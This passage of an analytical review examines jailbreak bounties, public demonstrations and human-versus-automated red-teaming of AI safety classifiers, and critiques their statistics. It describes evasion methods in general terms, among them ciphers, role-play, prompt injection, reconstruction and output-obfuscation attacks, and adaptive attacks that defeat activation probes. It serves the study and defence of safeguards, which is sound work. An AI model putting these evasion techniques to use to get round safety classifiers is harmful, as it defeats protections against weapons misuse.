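The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. They had put robustness first when setting the thresholds. The system in the automated test raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, so it could block far fewer requests that looked slightly suspicious.

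The two systems also followed different rules, since the prototype's constitution covered all four kinds of weapon and the later one covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic built the prototype's classifiers from a larger model and trained them partly on machine-generated attacks. The questions also differed, and an answer in the automated test had to cover only a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer to pass.

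The automated result of under 5% is a share of attempts, while the bounty result is the number of questions that each report answered. Testers also submitted the attacks they thought had worked and left out most of their failures, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the gap between human and automated attackers.

### Replaying the testers' prompts

Sharma and colleagues compared several versions of the system by rerunning a random 10% of the bounty prompts on each and grading the answers at the half-detail mark.

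| System | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Claude with refusal training | about 14% |
| Claude with an input classifier | 2% |
| Claude with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even on a model with no safeguards, 84% of the prompts failed. Sharma and colleagues think this happened because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers, so the model no longer answered the original questions. In the automated test, they had removed prompts that failed on a helpful-only model, so the 0.5% here and the 4.4% there are shares of very different sets of prompts.

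Adding both classifiers cut the success rate from 14% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 96%. This is close to the 95% reduction in the automated test, but the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. That strictness could explain some of the reduction, though blocking 44% of prompts at random would have lowered the rate only to about 8%.

Replay favours any system that the testers were not attacking, because testers follow up on whatever works. Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of prompts, but on different ones. A tester sends 1,000 prompts to the first system and 10 get through. The tester then writes ten close variants of each, and half of these 100 succeed. The first system has failed on 60 of 1,100 prompts, or 5.5%. If someone replays all 1,100 on the second system, about 11 will get through, or 1%. The second system looks more than five times as strong, although a tester who had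 attacked it directly would have found as many weaknesses.

Sharma and colleagues also tested an improved version of the classifiers in the same experiment. It followed the same rules as the prototype but refused much less Claude.ai traffic (about 1.74%), and the replayed prompts succeeded against it less often. The lower refusal rate is a real improvement, but the lower success rate is weaker evidence because no tester had searched for this version's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say the result may not be fully representative for this reason.

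The same bias makes Claude without classifiers look more resistant to attacks than it was. In the automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded and 14% failed against a later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone. If the bounty testers had faced only refusal training, they could probably have failed far less often than that, since they could have made their requests more directly. The replay therefore probably understates how much the classifiers helped, even though it overstates how well an untested replacement would hold up.

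### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Claude graded the answers by comparing them with the output of a model without safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues report that 13,960 people took part, holding more than 800,000 chats over an estimated 10,000 or more hours of testing. Their main figures cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level. These people accounted for over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours.

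Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak. Another's was borderline universal, because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change the jailbreak for some of the others. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, as HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains.

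On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 to the four winning entrants. All four finished after the announcement. The money may have attracted more effort, but they may also have just needed several days to work through the levels.

Successful methods included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous terms with harmless ones. The success of ciphers is a little surprising, because the input classifier in the automated test had instructions to flag them. If the demonstration used the same instructions, people found encodings that the classifier missed.

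The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. These errors probably had little effect on the final count, because most affected users reran the grader themselves and Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had stopped at the last level.

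Anthropic did not publish a refusal rate for the version in the demonstration. The 0.38-point increase in the same post is for the system in the automated test. Both systems dealt with chemical weapons, but Anthropic did not say that they were the same. Without a refusal rate for the demonstration version, we can't tell how much its protection inconvenienced ordinary users.

The automated test produced a low score, and no single disguise got the system to answer all ten questions. In the demonstration, however, people found a universal jailbreak against a similar system within a week. Their attack may not have been on the automated test's fixed list.

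The human results also support part of the automated finding, that the classifiers made jailbreaking much harder for most people. Only 2.4% of users got past the first question, and only about one in 85 of those 339 people finished. Anthropic later said that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers. This must refer to the demonstration, because the paid bounty found none.

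### How much the number of attackers explains

Several conditions besides the number of participants changed between the bounty and the demonstration, so the difference in their results may not be due to that alone.

| | Paid bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 passed a level, 13,960 in total |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 for the 339, over 10,000 in total |
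| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | After submitting a report, usually with one retry | From an automated grader during the attack |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | Not published |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The bounty's count of 183 and the demonstration's count of 339 used different rules. The bounty counted testers as active if they kept trying and the classifiers blocked them, whether or not they ever succeeded. The 339 people counted in the demonstration had all beaten at least one question, so applying the bounty's rule there would probably give a larger number.

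A larger crowd helps mainly by making it more likely that a few very capable people take part. The other 13,600 or so users can't have contributed any winning attacks, because none of them passed the first level. They averaged about half an hour each, while the 339 averaged about 11 hours and active testers in the bounty about 26.

Total effort doesn't explain much either. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, and discoveries happen independently, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is

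$$e^{-4720/3700}\approx 28\%.$$

If the participants in the demonstration spent 10,000 hours in total, the 28% rises to about 62%. The bounty could therefore have found nothing by luck, even against an equally weak system. If the borderline attack counts as a second discovery, the 28% falls to about 8%, so luck is a less convincing explanation but still possible.

Feedback probably made a considerable difference. Participants in the demonstration could change an attack, run the grader and immediately see whether the answer passed, whereas testers in the bounty had to submit a report first. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have even less information, because they could check dangerous instructions only by trying to follow them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, but a company could update them during real use after seeing repeated attacks.

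The prototype's refusal rate is another likely cause. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later tested a similar pair of classifiers with thresholds that refused only 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and testers found four attacks that got every question answered at half detail. That test used different questions and a newer model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds. But the four attacks make it hard to treat the bounty's clean result as evidence about a system people could use every day.

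Skill may matter more than the number of testers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies reports that every system tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which took from minutes to hours. Experts working outside one of Anthropic's later bounties found universal jailbreaks that the bounty's paid testers had missed, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

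## Human and automated attackers on the same targets, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's human and automated tests were too different to show whether people or programs are better at finding jailbreaks. In 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, tested both against the same defences, and people did much better. A year later, a study of an online hacking platform found that users who automated their attacks succeeded more often than those who worked by hand. The automated attackers in the two studies were very different, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

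### Scale AI's professional testers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. None uses a separate classifier.

- RR, short for representation rerouting and also called circuit breakers, alters the model's internal activations to disrupt harmful answers.
- Cygnet, a closed product from the company Gray Swan AI, also uses circuit breakers and stops when it detects harmful content.
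- LAT, or latent adversarial training, trains the model to resist disturbances to its internal activations.
- DERTA trains the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start.

The researchers left out defences trained against one specific attack, such as the GCG-trained model in HarmBench. They took 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran six published attacks on each, including GCG and PAIR, with default settings. Each attack put the whole request into one message. Two of the six used the model's weights and gradients, which an ordinary chatbot user can't see. The researchers also calculated a combined score, which counts a request as answered if any of the six attacks worked.

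The human testers were professionals, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release. They worked through a chat window, with unlimited messages and a choice of three randomness settings. A tester had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the answer was only partly successful, a second tester started again without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer then checked any claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried. One request could get up to 90 minutes of human effort.

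| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. LAT fits this claim well. RR does not, because people failed on almost half of the requests, and neither does DERTA, because automated attacks succeeded on two thirds of them. Cygnet fits with a reservation, because Li and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on it themselves. They took its success rates of zero from its developers' paper, where the system prompt may have been different, and they warn against comparing those rates directly with the human one.

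The ranking of the defences is still informative, because Cygnet looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but weaker against people. A developer who chose between them on automated scores might have picked Cygnet, which people could break more often.

Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, or about five each. The rates in the table imply about 685 successes. The difference is probably due to material they removed before publication, including many requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The published set therefore has the fewest examples in the hazard domains that classifiers like Anthropic's are built to cover, which makes it less useful as a held-out test of those classifiers.

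In another experiment, the testers attacked a model that had undergone machine unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. Li and colleagues report that the testers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biology questions, while the automated attacks combined recovered 25.6%. The testers had no technical background in biology and struggled to succeed in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours in total.

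Successful attempts in that experiment took 20.5 minutes on average, which leaves out the time testers spent on requests they never got answered. The 51.2% corresponds to 22 questions, so if each had one successful attempt, those attempts used only about 7.5 of the 240 hours. In the main test, successful attempts took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and these averages also leave out time spent on requests that were never answered.

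### Turns, time, ingenuity and adaptation

People in the main test could hold a conversation, and the automated attacks could not. Li and colleagues did not limit any of the people to one message or include an automated attack that used several, so their results can't separate the effect of being human from the effect of having more turns. They would have needed all four combinations:

| | One message | Several messages |
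|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | Tested |
| Automated attacks | Tested | Not tested |

Of the successful human attacks, 91.62% used more than one message. If that share was the same for LAT, people got answers with a single message on about 6% of the requests, compared with 10.0% for the automated attacks combined. This doesn't show that the whole human advantage came from using several messages, because the testers had no reason to fit an attack into one message and might have found other ways to succeed if they had been limited to one.

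An automated attacker can also benefit from more turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attacking program succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the increase to gradual steering and to learning from the model's replies. But more turns also give the attacker more attempts. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Repetition alone would probably give less than that, because some requests are harder to get answered than others. Still, an increase of this size isn't good evidence that conversation itself weakens a safeguard. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes more generally that a multi-turn attack may score higher because it writes better prompts, decides better when to retry or change direction, or searches for longer.

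Another way to isolate the effect of turns is to keep an attack's content and change only its format. *M2S* (2025) did this mainly with Scale AI's published conversations, merging each into a single prompt, and the merged prompts succeeded more often than the originals. This suggests that much of what the testers discovered, once known, works without a conversation. However, the published conversations contain only the testers' messages, so a replay sends the same messages however the model replies. The original testers would have responded to the new replies, so replays probably understate how well the multi-turn versions work. *M2S* also found that some tactics depended on having a conversation.

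*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared sending the same content in one message and spreading it over several. Some models were easier to jailbreak with one message and others with several, but the researchers ran each prompt only once, so part of the difference may be chance. Together, these results make it likely that conversation helped Scale AI's testers largely by letting them search for an attack that worked. They could learn something from each reply about what the model would accept and use it in the next message.

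Time is harder to compare because a person had 30 minutes, while an automated attack ran for a set number of steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difference and that human testing costs orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give different results. The automated attacks might have done better with larger budgets, and a real attacker could spend much longer than 30 minutes on one request.

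The testers also adapted to each defence. In a survey after the test, one said that a tactic they had relied on against Cygnet hardly worked on LAT, so they had to find another. Testers had no information from colleagues who had tried the same request, but they could use what they learned from one request on the next. PAIR and GCG respond to the model they are attacking, but nobody had redesigned them or changed their settings for these four defences.

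Later work suggests that this mattered a lot. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. It used static attacks, automated attacks adapted to each defence and, for some defences, a prize competition with over 500 human participants. The adapted automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers, the method against which Scale AI's testers had a 51.7% success rate. On 29 scenarios attempted by both people and an automated search, the people collectively succeeded on all 29, the search succeeded on 69%, and the best individual who tried every scenario succeeded on 75%.

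McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *STACK*, which tested a classifier pipeline built at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. On one set of clearly harmful requests, standard attacks had a 0% success rate, while an attack designed for that pipeline reached 71%.

The low automated scores in 2024 therefore reflect the use of unmodified published attacks more than the limits of automation. Human ingenuity was still necessary, since people had to study each defence and design the adapted attacks, but a program can then apply those attacks to thousands of requests.

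### Automation on the Crucible platform

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) compares people who worked by hand with people who used programs. The data come from Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to break AI systems in set challenges. The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many challenges, the user has to get a chatbot to reveal a secret string. Crucible checks solutions automatically, so the study avoids most of the problems that arise in grading harmful answers.

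The main result counts pairs of a user and a challenge. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they worked on only by hand and 69.5% of those where they used any automation. Mulla and colleagues say that 5.2% of users automated, but this figure appears to be the share of pairs, since automation occurred in 347 pairs and the user counts for the 30 challenges add up to about 6,600.

The platform did not record whether a user was running a program, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They worked with sessions, each a run of attempts by one user on one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. They labelled a session automated if it had over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They then trained a classifier on these labels and some hand-labelled sessions, and had two language models examine the sessions that looked likely to be automated.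 A session counted as automated if either model flagged it. The researchers say this probably mislabels some manual sessions.

These rules sort sessions partly by persistence. Someone who gave up after three attempts counted as a manual failure, while someone who made 1,000 attempts counted as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, eight attempts would produce at least one success about 8% of the time, and 472 attempts about 99% of the time. The actual difference in success rates was only 22 percentage points, so most of the extra automated attempts probably added little, but the number of attempts alone could still explain why automated sessions succeeded more often.

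Users also chose whether to automate. Those who could write a suitable program may have been more skilled or more committed, and might have solved more challenges by hand as well. Difficulty also affects the choice, since a challenge that can be solved by hand in five minutes doesn't need a program. Mulla and colleagues point out that automation was therefore more common on hard challenges, and suggest this may exaggerate the benefit of automation on those challenges.

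As a rough check, weighting the published results for each challenge by its number of automated pairs gives a manual success rate of about 48%, almost the same as the original 47.6%, so the choice of challenges doesn't explain the overall gap. Two challenges have a large effect because many people automated them and nobody solved them entirely by hand. Excluding these two, the success rates are about 71% with automation and 54% without. The weighting can't correct for differences in skill or persistence between users who tried the same challenge.

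Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and use programs to explore them. Their results don't clearly support this, because users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Selection could also explain the lower rate, since people may have been more likely to try both methods when they were stuck. In addition, a user who solved a challenge by hand after a program had failed still counted towards the automated total.

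According to the study, people working by hand sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning or close attention to context, while automation did best on those that required trying many variations. The advantage of working by hand was mostly speed, with successful manual users about 5.2 times faster at the median. However, users were also least likely to automate the challenges that could be solved quickly by hand.

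Manual success rates were higher than automated ones on only five of the 30 challenges. On one of the five the gap was a single percentage point, and each had at most about 15 users who automated their attacks. These numbers are too small to establish which kinds of challenge favour people. The solving times are also hard to interpret. For a chatbot connected to a database, for example, the paper gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes but lists no user who solved the challenge entirely by hand. That time may come from someone who used both methods.

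On Crucible, automation meant a person using a program, often one that changed its approach in response to the chatbot's replies. In Scale AI's test, it meant a published attack with default settings. It is therefore possible that skilled people beat unmodified programs and that people with programs also beat people without them.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Neither study held everything equal except the kind of attacker.

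| Condition | Li and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Same for three defences; Cygnet's automated scores came from another test | Same challenges, but some of the underlying models changed during the study |
| Questions | Same 240 requests | Users chose their own challenges |
| Turns and access | Several messages for people, one for programs; two programs saw the model's internals | Users chose a chat page or a programming interface |
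| Attempts | Up to three people with 30 minutes each; six programs with default settings | Average of 8.0 per manual session and 472.5 per automated one |
| Feedback | People saw every reply; programs used replies or internals in different ways | Both kinds of user could see replies and whether they had succeeded |
| Cost | Far higher for people | Not compared |
| Grader | A person and GPT-4o in both cases, but in a different order | Automatic check that the challenge was solved |

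Some of these conditions are easy to meet. Both sides can attack the same version of a system, with the same thresholds, and the tester can assign questions at random so that people don't pick the easy ones. The tester can separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of the attacker by having both humans and programs attack in single-turn and multi-turn formats. Feedback needs more attention, because a program may receive a classifier's exact score, which shows how close a blocked attempt came to succeeding, while a person may see only a refusal.

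The number of attempts can greatly change the result of a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack had 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while GCG had one response. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack led another by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when both were limited to five responses per request. The limit also changed how the attack that fell behind searched, so the smaller number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

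A useful control is to send the plain request, with no jailbreak, as many times as the attackers get to try. Otherwise, a tester could credit a person's ingenuity or a program's design for successes that came from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times to an older Llama 2 model, at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one answer graded as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, though with a different grader.

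Comparing groups of human attackers with automated attacks raises a similar problem. If hundreds of people attack a scenario and only one needs to succeed, the group gets hundreds of independent starts, while an automated search that runs once gets only one, even if it sends more prompts in total. A tester can compare the group with many separate runs of the search, or one person with one run, but should say which comparison they made.

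Comparisons of human and automated attackers usually can't equalize both the number of attempts and the cost. Suppose a tester costs $50 an hour and sends 30 messages in half an hour, while a program costs one cent per message. The $25 spent on the tester would buy 2,500 automated messages. If the tester succeeds on 60% of requests, and the program on 20% after 30 messages and 75% after 2,500, the tester does better at equal attempts but the program does better at equal cost. Developers need the equal-cost comparison to judge how much protection a safeguard gives against a cheap attack, and the equal-attempts comparison to judge how much each attempt reveals. Publishing success rates at several budgets would allow both comparisons.

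The grader must also be equally accurate for human and automated attacks, and using the same grader for both doesn't guarantee this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that translates requests into less common languages ranked first of eight under keyword matching, with 96.0% success, and last under a language-model grader, with 2.7%. In a sample of one model's responses, many of the attack's apparent successes only translated the request back into English. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring a human reviewer and GPT-4o to agree on every success. However, GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, while people found no harmful answers in a sample of 100 automated ones it had rejected. The human success rates are therefore probably somewhat too low. The comparison would be more reliable if graders didn't know whether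 a person or a program had produced each answer, and if they also checked a sample of the apparent failures from each side.

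## Constitutional Classifiers++: attackers held out, 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's second generation of Constitutional Classifiers against human attackers in two ways. They collected recorded attacks by people whose work they had never used in training. They also paid testers to attack four versions of the system live.

### What got past the first system

The first system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer. Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so that no piece looks suspicious, and have the model put them back together. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the user's message.

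The automated test of 2025 could easily have missed output obfuscation, because its held-out transformations disguised only the user's prompt.

These disguises also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed most of it. Given this difference, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find disguises that do even less damage.

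Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. If a user has told the model to substitute harmless words for dangerous ones, the answer may look harmless alone, but the user's message shows the substitution. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to detect once the model starts to answer, because the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block. The researchers could therefore use an ordinary input classifier as an exchange classifier without special training. It needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read the answers too.

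### Screening every exchange cheaply

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues arranged classifiers in a two-stage cascade. The first stage uses little compute, scores every exchange, and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. Because a flag from the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the first stage can flag far more traffic than a service could reasonably block. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, which limits how robust the whole system can be.

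In the final version, which they call production-grade, the first stage is a linear probe. While a model reads and writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. Let $\psi_t$ be the activations at token $t$. The probe multiplies them by learned weights $W$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a probability of harm:

$$p_t=\sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\big).$$

The system averages the raw scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the guarded model has already done nearly all of it. During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The final score there gave the probe a weight of 0.55 and an external classifier 0.45. The whole system used 3.5% of the computation that the first design needed.

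### Recorded attacks from unfamiliar people

The static test used about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues excluded any tester whose exchanges had been used in training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Other researchers often allow many more false positives. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that use a model's activations, tests them at false-positive rates of 5% and 1%.

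A tester who finds a promising approach will reuse it with slightly different wording or another question, and may send hundreds of variants. Holding out all of that tester's attacks keeps every variant out of the training data, whereas a random split would leave some in.

A held-out attacker may also use a trick that nobody at the company had listed, whereas in the 2025 test Anthropic's researchers could only leave out of training the transformations they already knew about. Even with a familiar trick, the attacker makes many small choices that no list of transformations covers, such as how to open the conversation, how quickly to escalate and what to try after a refusal.

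Held-out testers may still use techniques that appear in the training data, though. Testers read the same published jailbreaks, and in a bounty they all work on the same few questions. If testers in the training and test data both used role-play, the classifier had already trained on that technique. A good score is therefore evidence that protection carries over to other people from the same pool, but not necessarily to a new attack family. To test both, a developer would have to hold out some testers and remove certain attack families from everyone else's exchanges.

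Anthropic's split tests whether a classifier trained on some people's attacks can handle attacks by others. One experiment in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead holds out each of ten attack sources in turn, counting all human-written jailbreaks as one source alongside programs such as GCG and PAIR. Holding out the human-written source tests whether a detector trained on the other sources can handle human jailbreaks at all.

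The best probe, which used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times the size. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. The two external classifiers' scores were more closely correlated, so the probe and the Haiku classifier probably miss different attacks.

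Whether 1.4% is a good result depends on how many of these attacks would succeed with no classifier. In the replay of prompts from the first bounty, only about 14% succeeded against Claude's refusal training alone. If that rate were the same here, 1.4% would mean that the probe missed about one harmful answer in ten.

The attackers were also held out of training, but Cunningham and colleagues used the test set for tuning, choosing the weights for combining classifiers that minimised the attack success rate on it. A single weight can't adapt much to thousands of exchanges, and they found that equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier. But they also compared loss functions, numbers of layers and amounts of averaging on the same kind of recorded attacks. The 1.4% result is for the best design, so a new group of testers would probably succeed slightly more often.

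Two further choices make the result look better than it might in use. The test counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after the harmful part of the answer had gone out, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate. The choice of threshold also obscures a drawback for scientists, because at the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

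More seriously, the recorded attackers could not respond to the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe that blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. *Beyond AUROC* also cites earlier work in which attackers who knew about a detector optimised the model's activations to evade it. That method is harder to use against Anthropic because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for detecting cyber misuse of Google's models, likewise found that probes complement external classifiers, but that both still perform poorly on data that differ from their training data.

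### Live attacks on four systems

In the live rounds, testers tried to find one jailbreak that would get answers to eight questions about the four kinds of weapon. An answer passed if it reached half detail, as in the first bounty. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the eight answers passed. Because some systems received many more attacks than others, their main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

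The 95% intervals below follow from the counts, on the assumption that testers made each discovery independently.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
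| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The system in the first row is a new implementation of the 2025 design, with rules for all four kinds of weapon and thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Anthropic describes the production-grade system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The drop from the new implementation's 0.073% is only about 32%, and the production-grade system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

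Cunningham and colleagues also measured the refusal rates under different conditions. For the production-grade system, they used a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without blocking it. To compare systems, they generally used the first week after each one went into service. The rates include correct refusals, so the share of harmless requests refused must be lower.

Testers reported how long they had spent developing each attack. Against the separate classifiers, four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after 27 hours on average. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, and the single one in the production-grade system took 30.

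Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the minimum tends to fall as people find more attacks, even if the systems are equally hard to break. For example, if discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 discoveries would take about 2.3 hours on average. The reported times also leave out the work of testers who found nothing. In the production-grade round, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total to find one vulnerability.

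### How easily luck could explain the result

The production-grade system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it also received the fewest queries. If it had been exactly as weak as the separate classifiers, the expected number of vulnerabilities would have been

$$\lambda=198\times\frac{13}{695}\approx 3.7.$$

When discoveries are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is

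$$P(X\le 1)=e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 12\%.$$

The counts alone therefore don't establish that the production-grade system is stronger. The calculation also treats the earlier rate as exact, although it comes from only 13 vulnerabilities. An alternative calculation pools the 14 vulnerabilities from both rounds. The production-grade system received 22% of the queries, so if the two systems were equally weak, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in its round.

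Finding no attack that answered all eight questions at half detail is even weaker evidence. Testers found four such attacks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers. At that rate, they would find about 1.1 on average in 198,000 queries, and none about 32% of the time.

The evidence for the exchange classifier has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than with separate classifiers, though the published rates give a ratio of about 2.1. At the rate for separate classifiers, testers would have found an average of about 4.2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer about 21% of the time.

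The difference is clearer when rounds are combined. The last three systems, which all evaluate the answer in the context of the question, had a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the underlying rates were equal, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that exchange classifiers help, and it fits the explanation of why the older design failed.

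These calculations assume that discoveries are independent, but a tester who finds one working attack may submit several related ones. Such clustering makes very low and very high counts more common, so the chance of seeing one or none would probably be higher than 12%.

A fairly small amount of extra testing would have settled whether the vulnerability rate had fallen. If testers had sent about 254,000 queries and still found only one vulnerability, the chance of finding so few at the earlier rate would have been 5%.

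### What changed between the rounds

Even a large difference in the counts wouldn't show that the classifiers caused it, because Anthropic also changed other things, including the guarded model, which went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the switch to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The model could still affect the result in either direction. Better refusal training would make attacks harder, while a more capable model might understand a more elaborately disguised request and still give a detailed answer.

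Anthropic changed the bounty before the two-stage round and kept the new rules for the production-grade round. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions, with their rubrics, to practise on. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid extra for answers with at least 75% of an unprotected model's detail, and paid less for attacks that worked on few questions. More practice and better rewards should have helped testers find serious vulnerabilities. The new questions could have been easier or harder than the old ones.

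Under the new rules, testers also had less reason to limit their queries, because queries no longer used up their credits. If they sent twice as many queries to explore the same ideas, the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries would halve even if the safeguard stayed the same. In the production-grade round, testers averaged about 114 queries per hour, or one every 32 seconds, so some of them were probably using programs to send queries.

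The researchers also counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using their access for other purposes. The filter is sensible, but it makes the denominator depend partly on the classifier. A stricter classifier would refuse more of a casual user's queries, which could add all of that user's queries to the count.

The two-stage and production-grade rounds had the same bounty rules, so they are easier to compare. At the two-stage cascade's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The counts are therefore almost no evidence that the production-grade system is more robust. They are compatible with it being about as robust with an eighth of the compute, which would still be a considerable improvement for a company that runs classifiers on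 all its traffic.

A cleaner experiment would test the systems at the same time on the same model, assign testers to them at random, and count vulnerabilities per hour as well as per query.

### Experts outside the bounty

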